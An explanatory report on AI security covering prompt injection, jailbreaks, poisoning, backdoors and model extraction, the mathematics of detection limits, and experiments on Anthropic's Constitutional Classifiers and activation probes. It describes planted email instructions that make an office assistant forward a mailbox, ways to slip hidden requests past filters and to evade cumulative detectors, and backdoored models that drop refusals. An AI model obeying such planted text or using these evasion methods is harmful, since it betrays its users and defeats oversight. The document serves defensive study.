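# Detecting attacks on AI systems as they happen, and assessing their weaknesses at regular intervals

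## How AI systems are attacked, and the two practices that answer it

Attackers can type a request into an artificial intelligence (AI) system, plant text where the system will read it, tamper with its training data, or query it so often that its answers reveal how it works. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four aims: to put the system out of service, to make it work incorrectly, to obtain private information, and to get around the restrictions its owner has placed on its use.

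Organisations defend AI systems with automated detection and regular risk assessment. In automated detection, software monitors a running system and flags attacks as they happen. In regular risk assessment, people examine the system at set intervals for weaknesses an attacker might use, and estimate how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do.

### An office assistant

An assistant that a company gives to its office staff can illustrate both practices. It is built on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece after training on a very large body of writing. The software around the model lets it open the user's mail, read web pages and send messages. Because the assistant acts through these tools, it counts as an agent. A user might ask it to summarise the morning's mail, look up a supplier's price on the web and write back to the supplier. Reading the mail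 and the web brings strangers' text into the model, and writing back lets the model act on the outside world.

Researchers test attacks and defences in simulated working environments. *AgentDojo* (2024) provides four, including one with mail, a calendar and a cloud drive and another with chat messages, web pages and files. Its legitimate tasks can take up to 18 tool calls in a row. The hostile tasks planted among them range from sending a generic email to giving away a two-factor authentication code.

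### Seven attacks on the assistant

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. The attacker is the user, who wants those answers. A jailbreak that works on most questions in a domain is called universal, and anyone who has a copy can reuse it.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which usually come before whatever the user types. A user who overrides these instructions can make the assistant use its tools in ways the developer prohibited, or reveal the system prompt, which may be a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Direct prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking because an attacker can use a jailbreak to override a system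 prompt.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the instructions, and the user is usually the victim. The attacker plants them in something the assistant will read during an ordinary task, such as an incoming email or a web page, and the model carries them out as if the user had asked. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists stealing the user's sensitive data and running malicious code among the possible results. An attacker could have the assistant forward selected emails, or send the planted text to everyone in the user's contact list so that the attack spreads without further effort from the attacker.

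Poisoning happens before anyone uses the assistant. An attacker who slips material into the training data, for instance by taking over a website the developer collects text from, can change how the finished model answers particular questions. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a secret word or pattern chosen by the attacker appears. The assistant might handle mail correctly for months, then drop its refusals or write a false summary when it encounters that word. Backdoors in a ready-made model can survive later training by the company that adopts it, and even extra safety training, so a company that builds its assistant on someone else's model may inherit one.

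An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. The attacker gains one wrong decision in their favour. The best-known cases come from computer vision, where models classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. In an office, an attacker could alter the image of a scanned invoice so that the assistant files a fraudulent bill as genuine.

An attacker can try to copy a model by querying it repeatedly, which is known as model extraction. Published attacks on commercial language models have extracted only part of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that recovered the internal dimensions of such models and one of their layers. Each query in these attacks can look harmless on its own.

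An attacker who has a user's password or access key can log in and have the assistant read the user's mailbox and send messages, without needing to trick it with deceptive text. Assistants can also leak credentials. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including a takeover of accounts on DeepSeek's AI service. In another, instructions hidden in a code file could lead the programming assistant Claude Code to read access keys and send them to an outside server, using a command that its developers had mistakenly exempted from human approval.

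### Exploitation and manipulation

Exploitation means using a weakness in an AI system to obtain data, an action, a forbidden answer or a copy of the model that the attacker should not have. Manipulation means changing what the system does by shaping its inputs, its training data or its stored memory. Exploitation describes what the attacker gains and manipulation describes the method, so an attack can involve either without the other. Model extraction is only exploitation, because the attacker copies the model using queries that it answers as its developers intended. Hidden text on a web page that makes an AI assistant praise a mediocre product is only manipulation, because the attacker obtains no private data and does not misuse anyone's account.

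The planted email that makes the assistant forward a mailbox is both at once. This worry is common enough that NIST added bulk data theft to the tasks in the mail-and-calendar office of *AgentDojo-Inspect*, its extended version of the test environment.

A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app shows that an attacker can manipulate an AI system once and keep exploiting it long afterward. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how text in an untrusted document or website could get into the app's long-term memory, after which the app would send all the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled. A defender looking for suspicious instructions had one good chance to catch the attack, when the text entered the memory, while a defender looking for outgoing data had a new chance each time the user typed something.

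### Why ordinary security tools miss many of these attacks

Conventional scanners look mostly for recognisable patterns, such as malicious code in an attachment, a link to a known bad address or a malformed database request. The planted email may contain none of these. Its hostile part is a sentence in plain English, which is dangerous only because a model with access to a mailbox will read it.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's data separate from the command so that the data can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent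 fix. A model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process marks which parts are instructions and which are material to read. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them.

Experimental evidence supports this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine of the leading models of the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Better-worded prompts, automatically optimised prompts and additional training all failed to produce reliable separation while keeping the model useful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traced the problem to how models internally represent the source of a passage, which depends on how the passage sounds rather than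 on its label.

Developers label outside text, set it apart with markers and add warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers these measures good engineering but not a hard security boundary. Whether anyone can build such a boundary into a model is an open question. The survey lists designs to try, including input blocks that the model could read but that could never change its goals or permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past any separation that relies on the model. A long series of broken defences supports this conjecture, but it has not been proved.

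Filtering for telltale phrases misses attacks and flags innocent text. An attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, as David C points out. When Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched web pages for nearly 4,000 such phrases in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they had to weed out tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles about prompt injection.

Older security tools can still detect some attacks on AI systems. If the publisher of a training dataset also publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the files, a developer can detect that someone has swapped one. Using a stolen password leaves traces in login records, which security teams have long checked.

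### Where a detector can sit

A detector is any automated component that scores an event as hostile or harmless. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies on prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort detectors by whether they examine the model's input, output or internal state. Detectors can also examine the outside material an assistant reads, its use of tools and the activity of its regular users.

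| Place | What the detector has to work with | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | The request, before the model answers | Instructions that arrive later, by mail or web |
| Retrieved content | Mails, pages and tool outputs, before the model reads them | A hostile user; wording that looks like ordinary business |
| Internal activations | The model's numerical states while it processes text | Attacks whose internal traces resemble normal work |
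| Reply | The answer itself, and so any harm in it | Actions that the answer does not mention |
| Tool call | The exact action, with recipient and contents, before it happens | Harmful answers that need no tool |
| Account history | Logins, query volumes and failed attempts across many sessions | A single attack that succeeds at the first try |

The planted mail passes through nearly all of these points. The prompt is a harmless request to summarise the morning's mail. The planted mail first appears in the retrieved content. While the model reads it, an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal states) may detect a pattern that distinguishes hostile text from harmless text. The reply can be a flawless summary, but the tool call contains a message to an unknown address with half the mailbox in it.

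Because the reply matters more in detecting a jailbreak, some developers use an exchange classifier, a model that judges the reply together with its prompt while the reply is still being written. A question about a chemical and its answer may each look harmless alone but harmful when read together. Such checks take computing time, which a cascade can reduce by using a fast detector to check everything and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one.

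Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can also fool detectors built on language models, and that these detectors may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. A check at the tool call can avoid this, because a fixed rule can compare an action with a list of permitted ones without interpreting any prose. The check also works whether the action results from an outsider's trick or the model's own error. But the rule is hard to write, because the user of an office assistant, for example, sometimes does want to write to a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such changing, loosely worded tasks into exact permissions as an unsolved research problem.

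Account history helps because attackers rarely get everything right on the first try. David C expects them to need to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as a sign of its early stages.

### Four measures of a detector

Suppose the assistant's mail detector has run for a month. Its detection rate is the share of hostile mails that it flagged, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless mails that it flagged. Precision is the share of flagged mails that were hostile, and it is the measure that most directly affects the analyst reviewing the alerts. The base rate is the share of all mails that were hostile. Improving the detector does not change the base rate, but the base rate strongly affects precision. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can leave the analyst with mostly false alarms.

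A team can see how a detector behaves without risking damage by running it as a shadow deployment, which records its verdicts on live traffic but does not act on them. Someone must still decide which events were hostile, and that judgement is less certain than the resulting percentages make it seem. When Hong and colleagues had an automated judge rescore the same outputs using different descriptions of the harmful behaviour, the measured success of the attacks changed.

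### Detection, response and risk assessment

Detection produces a flag but does not itself change the system's behaviour, which is why Hong and colleagues separate it from mitigation, the active kind of defence. Response is what people or programs do after a flag: hold back a message, end a conversation, suspend an account or repair the weakness.

A risk assessment is a structured estimate of which attacks are possible, how likely they are and what harm they would do. This follows NIST's definition of risk, which combines the extent of a threat with the severity of the outcome. How much risk to accept is a separate decision, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to each organisation because it depends heavily on how the system is used. They also explain that assessments need repeating because a test measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and its result can go out of date when attackers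 invent a new method or developers train the model further. Even a recent result may understate the weaknesses, because real attackers can have more time, resources or luck than the testers.

The assessment determines what the detectors monitor. David C asks designers to work out how an attacker could corrupt the system, what the attacker would want and what normal use looks like, then use the answers to decide what to log. Alerts and incidents then feed back into the assessment.

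The first assessment of the office assistant might show that anyone can put text in front of the model by sending an email, and that the assistant can send email itself. By David C's reckoning, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with the assistant's tools, which here means reading the user's mail and writing to anyone in the user's name. One remedy is to change the design, for example by removing the sending tool while the model processes mail from outsiders. If the company finds that too restrictive, its security team can put one detector on incoming mail and another on outgoing messages, and log every tool call.

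Some weeks later, the outgoing detector holds back a message to an address the user has never written to. An analyst traces the message to instructions inside a PDF attachment, a kind of file the incoming detector does not open. The team extends the scan to attachments and raises its estimate of how likely an attack by this route is. It also keeps the file as a test case for the next red-team exercise, an authorised attempt to break the assistant to find and measure its weaknesses.

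## What mathematics says about the limits of detection

Probability theory shows how accurate a detector must be before its alerts are worth reading, and how many requests it must see before it can recognise a slow attack. Computer scientists have also proved that some detectors must miss some attacks. All these results depend on assumptions, and a defender can sometimes design a system so that one of the assumptions is false.

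### Rare attacks and false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. This mistake, the base-rate fallacy, applies equally to alarms about computer attacks.

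Bayes' rule gives the correct figure. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all events that are hostile and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share of all events that are harmless and flagged.

Suppose an AI service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 100 of them hostile, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 95 hostile exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 8.7%, and an analyst has to open eleven or twelve alerts on average to find one attack.

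| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Catching every attack would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To reach 50% precision, the service has to cut its false alarms to 95 a day, a rate of about 0.0095%, which is roughly a tenth of the original rate.

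Axelsson considered a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%. At 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%. He then compared published test results with a target of 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and he treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect. The formula holds for any base rate, but to calculate a detector's precision in use, an operator has to estimate how many attacks the service receives.

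For the same reason, precision measured in a laboratory can mislead. On a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless exchanges, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. If the exchanges in the test resemble those in real traffic, a buyer can reuse the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but needs to recalculate precision for the proportion of real exchanges that are hostile.

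The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that a detector works. In the example, only about one unflagged exchange in 200,000 is hostile, but even with a detector that never flagged anything, only one in 10,000 would be.

Adding a second detector to form a cascade can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second detector examines only the 1,095 flagged exchanges, recognises 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, for a precision of 90%. The gain shrinks if both detectors misclassify the same material, such as a harmless article that quotes an attack.

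Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms an analyst will tolerate. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false.

### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a detector's score must be before the system acts. The best threshold depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each do.

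Let p be the probability that an exchange is hostile, given everything the detector has observed. Flagging the exchange is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is hostile, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

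The left side is the odds that the exchange is hostile, so a defender should flag it when those odds exceed the ratio of the two costs.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is among hostile exchanges than among harmless ones. Multiplying the old odds that an exchange is hostile by this ratio gives the new odds. In the example, the odds start at about 1 to 10,000, and an alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. The alert raises the odds to about 0.095, which is equivalent to the same 8.7% probability.

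Suppose a missed attack costs $10,000. If having an analyst check an alert costs $10, the cost ratio is 0.001 and every alert is worth checking. If the service instead suspends the account automatically, and suspending an innocent customer costs $1,000, the ratio is 0.1 and the alert falls just short of justifying suspension. A service can therefore set a separate threshold for each response.

An organisation that cannot quantify the harm from a missed attack can instead set a limit on false alarms and look for the detector that misses the fewest attacks within that limit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) covers, shows that the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. To use this test, the defender must know how the evidence is distributed in both hostile and harmless cases. A defender of an AI system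 usually has plenty of harmless examples but few hostile ones, and attackers change their wording once they learn what raises the detector's score.

The cost rule also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. If Axelsson is right about operators, each false alarm makes the analyst less likely to take the next alert seriously, so a thousand false alarms do more than a thousand times the harm of one. The rule also assumes that flagging an attack prevents its harm. If an alert arrives after the attacker has taken the data, the defender should count only the damage that a response can still prevent.

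*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma that arises when hackers are a tiny share of users: acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them. Waiting makes sense when the same user's later requests can add to the evidence.

### Adding up weak signals

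Someone who is copying a model or refining a jailbreak may send many requests, each only slightly more suspicious than normal. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for detecting changes in a stream of data, adds these slight suspicions together. The defender keeps a running total S for each account, starting at zero, and updates it after every request:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of request t)

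The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition, so a request more typical of attackers raises the total and one more typical of ordinary users lowers it. The total cannot fall below zero, which prevents a long history of innocent requests from offsetting suspicious ones made after a thief steals the account. If five requests contribute −0.6, 0.4, −0.7, 1.2 and 0.8, the total after each request is 0, 0.4, 0, 1.2 and 2.0.

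During an attack the total rises by some average gain per request, so the delay before an alarm is roughly h divided by that gain. Suppose hostile requests receive suspicion scores one standard deviation higher on average than harmless ones, and both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The average gain is then 0.5, and with h = 7 the test needs about 14 hostile requests to raise an alarm. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h on the average number of harmless requests before a false alarm, which is about 1,100 for h = 7.

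| Threshold h | Hostile requests before an alarm | Harmless requests per false alarm, at least | False alarms per million harmless requests, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 14 | 1,100 | 910 |
| 10 | about 20 | 22,000 | 45 |
| 14 | about 28 | 1,200,000 | 0.8 |

Doubling the threshold from 7 to 14 doubles the delay but cuts the limit on false alarms more than a thousandfold. For the service with a million exchanges a day, the limit falls from about 900 false alarms a day to less than one. If an attacker has to keep trying, the defender can therefore get around the base-rate problem, but a couple of dozen hostile requests will get through first.

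No test is fastest for every moment at which an attack might begin. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that he therefore compared tests that meet a given limit on false alarms by their worst-case average delay. As Xie and colleagues recount, Lorden showed that the cumulative-sum test approaches the best possible result as the permitted false-alarm rate shrinks, and later work proved a slight variant exactly optimal. If the assumptions hold, a defender cannot improve on the worst case with a cleverer algorithm and would need better evidence from each request.

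The delay figures are approximate. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) compares formulas with simulations for a related test, which raises an alarm once the probability that a change has occurred passes a threshold. For the same one-standard-deviation shift and a loose threshold, the formula gives a delay of 10.3 observations and the simulation gives 6.9. With a very strict threshold, the formula gives 30.2 and the simulation gives 27.6.

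Faint signals take much longer to detect, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out for financial data. If hostile requests score only a tenth of a standard deviation higher than normal ones, the average gain per request falls to 0.005, and the test with h = 7 needs about 1,400 requests.

An attacker can also cancel the upward drift by alternating hostile and harmless requests, since a harmless request in the example lowers the total by 0.5 on average. Spreading the attack over many accounts, with fewer than 14 requests in each, has a similar effect. The defender can pool accounts that share a payment card or network address, but the pool will also contain more innocent traffic. The standard results assume that requests are independent and that normal behaviour stays the same. Neither assumption quite holds when an employee starts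 a new project and asks the assistant unfamiliar questions.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

The limits so far apply to detectors that have some usable evidence. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that has none. The paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing hostile prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can reliably distinguish from the innocent ones.

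The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but takes a long, fixed time to solve. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

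The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's solution decrypts it. To hide the request, the attacker takes a program that makes random choices as it writes innocent prompts, and replaces those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random. The resulting text reads like any other innocent prompt. The specially built model works backwards from the text to the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it, but the filter does not have time to solve the puzzle.

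The puzzle's difficulty is an unproven assumption, but it has survived decades of use and a defender should not count on it failing. The other premises give more room:

- **Varied prompts.** A tool that accepts only a short list of fixed commands leaves no space to hide a message. An office assistant that takes free text cannot use this escape.
- **A fast filter.** A defender can pay for a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that one might then use the filter's model instead of the untrusted one, and that someone still has to make sure the filter itself is safe. A cascade does not escape, because its cheap first stage decides what the expensive stage sees.
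- **No view of the inside.** The proof covers filters that can query the model but cannot read its internal states while it runs. An activation probe could look at the model after it has decrypted the request. The theorem does not rule this out, though it gives no assurance that a probe would succeed.
- **A model built to decode the message.** A developer who trained the model and controlled the process has little reason to expect this ability. A company that adopts a stranger's model has less assurance.

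Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in software on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a reason for caution, but the proof does not show that any existing model can be attacked in this way. They also prove stronger versions that defeat every filter with a practical running time, including filters slower than the model. In those versions, the model is set up from the start in a way that helps the attacker, because it either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses.

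In the main construction, the harmful answer appears in the open, so checking the reply could catch it. Ball and colleagues also prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It requires a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognise from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that building an output filter is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. An exchange classifier that looks for weapon-making instructions is much closer to this easy case. It is still unknown whether models trained in the ordinary way have prompts that are as well hidden as the constructed ones.

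### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model with a hidden ability to decode secret messages is one kind of backdoored model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a customer could discover a backdoor before using a model. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

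One construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. A tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee applies to testers who only query the model. Someone who reads its code or weights might notice the signature check but still could not trigger it.

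The other construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of model. Both have a single layer of randomly chosen features, followed by a trained decision rule. The dishonest firm follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell these numbers from genuine ones, an inspector would have to solve problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe are intractable.

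Both constructions require a dishonest trainer, so the simplest defence is to train the model oneself. A customer who rents only computing power can ask for a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could, for example, supply. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. If the customer also buys expertise, there is no agreed training procedure to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case for future work.

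Some backdoors survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any neural network, at similar size and with one extra layer, so that the standard training method leaves the network and any backdoor in it unchanged. It is an open question whether backdoors that survive inspection can also survive further training.

A customer can also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. They run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the results, so that a small change to the input no longer flips the decision. This works if the attacker's changes are smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.

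The theorems are about classifiers and do not establish that someone can hide a backdoor this thoroughly in a large language model. They also cover only inspection of the model itself. A bank can still audit approved loans against income records, and an office assistant with a perfectly hidden backdoor still has to make a visible tool call to forward a mailbox. With the backdoors that survive inspection, the attacker makes the same change to every input, so an investigator who obtained one altered application and its original could work out the change and look for it in other applications.

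### Detecting altered inputs

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that detecting an adversarial example and classifying it correctly are closely linked tasks. Many researchers have hoped that detection would be easier, because a system that scans invoices, for instance, could reject a doctored image without working out what the original showed.

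He considers a detector that is a classifier with the option of refusing to answer. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the right label or refuses. He shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never refuses and is equally robust at distance ε/2.

The new classifier runs the detector on the altered image and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search must succeed, because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. The label must also be right, because the image found is at most ε/2 from the altered image, which is at most ε/2 from the original. The image found is therefore within ε of the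 original, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

Tramèr used this result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector, for small colour photographs, was reported to be 75% accurate against alterations up to a size of 2.9. That implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that size, where the best known classifier was 30% accurate. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and other researchers later broke some of them. Defences with mathematical guarantees fitted the predicted relation much better. The best guaranteed classifier scored 39% at one size of alteration, and a guaranteed detector scored 37% at twice that size.

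The theorem requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure for a sticker or patch on an image, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not meet this requirement. The theorem also does not cover instructions planted in an email, because it applies only to changes that leave the correct label the same. Adding a hostile instruction to a harmless email changes the correct label to hostile.

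Robustness here also means withstanding the worst possible alteration within the given distance, but real attackers have to find that alteration. A defender who limits the number of attempts and suspends accounts after repeated failures may be well protected by a detector that an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually beat. Such a defender should still test against people who know how the detector works, since the inflated claims came largely from tests that excluded them.

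The search inside the constructed classifier would take far too long on a real neural network, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier of matching robustness does. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because the evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of training data than by a shortage of computing power. He considers it implausible that his method could prove the link without the slow search, but leaves open whether another method could. He does not claim that either task is impossible, since people can recognize images despite small alterations and some efficient method therefore presumably exists.

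## Controlled experiments on detectors that screen conversations

Theorems describe the worst an attacker could do, but we need experiments to measure how often real attackers get past a detector and how much the detector costs to run. The most detailed published experiments tested Constitutional Classifiers, a series of detectors that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind and two university groups published related experiments in 2026.

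### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. One constitution, about chemical weapons, permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and restricted advice on purifying controlled chemicals.

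A language model without safety training then wrote questions in every category, along with answers to them. Software produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, and a language model devised further attacks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results and on harmless text, which kept false alarms down. The procedure makes up for a shortage of real hostile examples. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new data.

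One classifier screened the prompt, and the other screened the reply as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the reply off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took part actively. They tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

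A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Sharma and colleagues did not test this version against human attackers, so the only evidence from human attackers is for an earlier version that was too strict to use.

A further test measured how much each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human attackers. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier cut the figure to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Most of the protection against these attackers came from the separate classifiers, and training the model to refuse added little.

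### Judging the prompt and the reply together

In further testing, attackers found ways to make the prompt look harmless to one classifier and the reply look harmless to the other. For example, the reply "use the second one, but slowly" makes no sense to a reader who has not seen the question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with an exchange classifier. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone. As the model writes its reply, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the reply so far. A disguised request often becomes recognisable during the reply, because the model has to interpret the request before answering.

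Attackers could still disguise both halves, but they may then get a worse answer from the model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Because the two results differed so much, the researchers thought others could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

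Anthropic reused its prompt classifier, which it had built from a small model called Claude Haiku 3.5, and ran it on whole exchanges. This cost about 50% more than running the old pair of classifiers, because the old reply classifier was a smaller model. The change gave the detector more context and also meant that a more capable model read the replies, so comparing the two systems cannot separate these effects.

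### What a cascade costs

A cascade can reduce the extra expense of an exchange classifier. If c1 is the cost of running the cheap detector on one exchange, c2 the cost of running the expensive one, and p the share of exchanges passed on, the average cost per exchange is

total = c1 + p × c2

In Anthropic's cascade, the first detector used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. With c2 set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, so the cascade uses less than half the compute needed to run the second detector on every exchange. The first detector accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

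The full system reportedly cuts compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the earlier exchange classifier. By the formula, the cascade itself contributes a factor of about 2.3. Most of the rest came from building the more compute-intensive detector on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and from more efficient software, which together cut that detector's compute about threefold.

Many false alarms are acceptable from the first detector, which uses less compute than the second, because each one takes some computing time and does not cause a refusal. Missed attacks are more serious because they never reach the second detector. If the first detector passes on 98% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first detector's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red-team exercises.

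Under this formula, the total cost would fall by only 23% even if the expensive detector were free. To save much more, Anthropic needed a much cheaper way to screen everything.

### Reading the model's internal states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The model has to calculate these numbers anyway to write its reply. An activation probe reuses them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

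z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of internal numbers at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a fixed offset. The score z_t is called a logit, and the probe converts it to a probability of harm with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)). A score of 0 gives 50%, 4 gives 98% and −4 gives 2%.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

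z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one of sixteen tokens scores 8 and the rest score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the probe classifies the text as harmless. Harmful passages usually raise the score for many tokens in a row, so averaging does not hide them. In live use the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

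Training was also difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict after every token. For example, two exchanges might begin with the same polite question about laboratory equipment, but only one goes on to weapon-making and is labelled "harmful". Ordinary training penalises the probe at every token according to the exchange's label, so the probe would learn to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, even though nothing in it is harmful.

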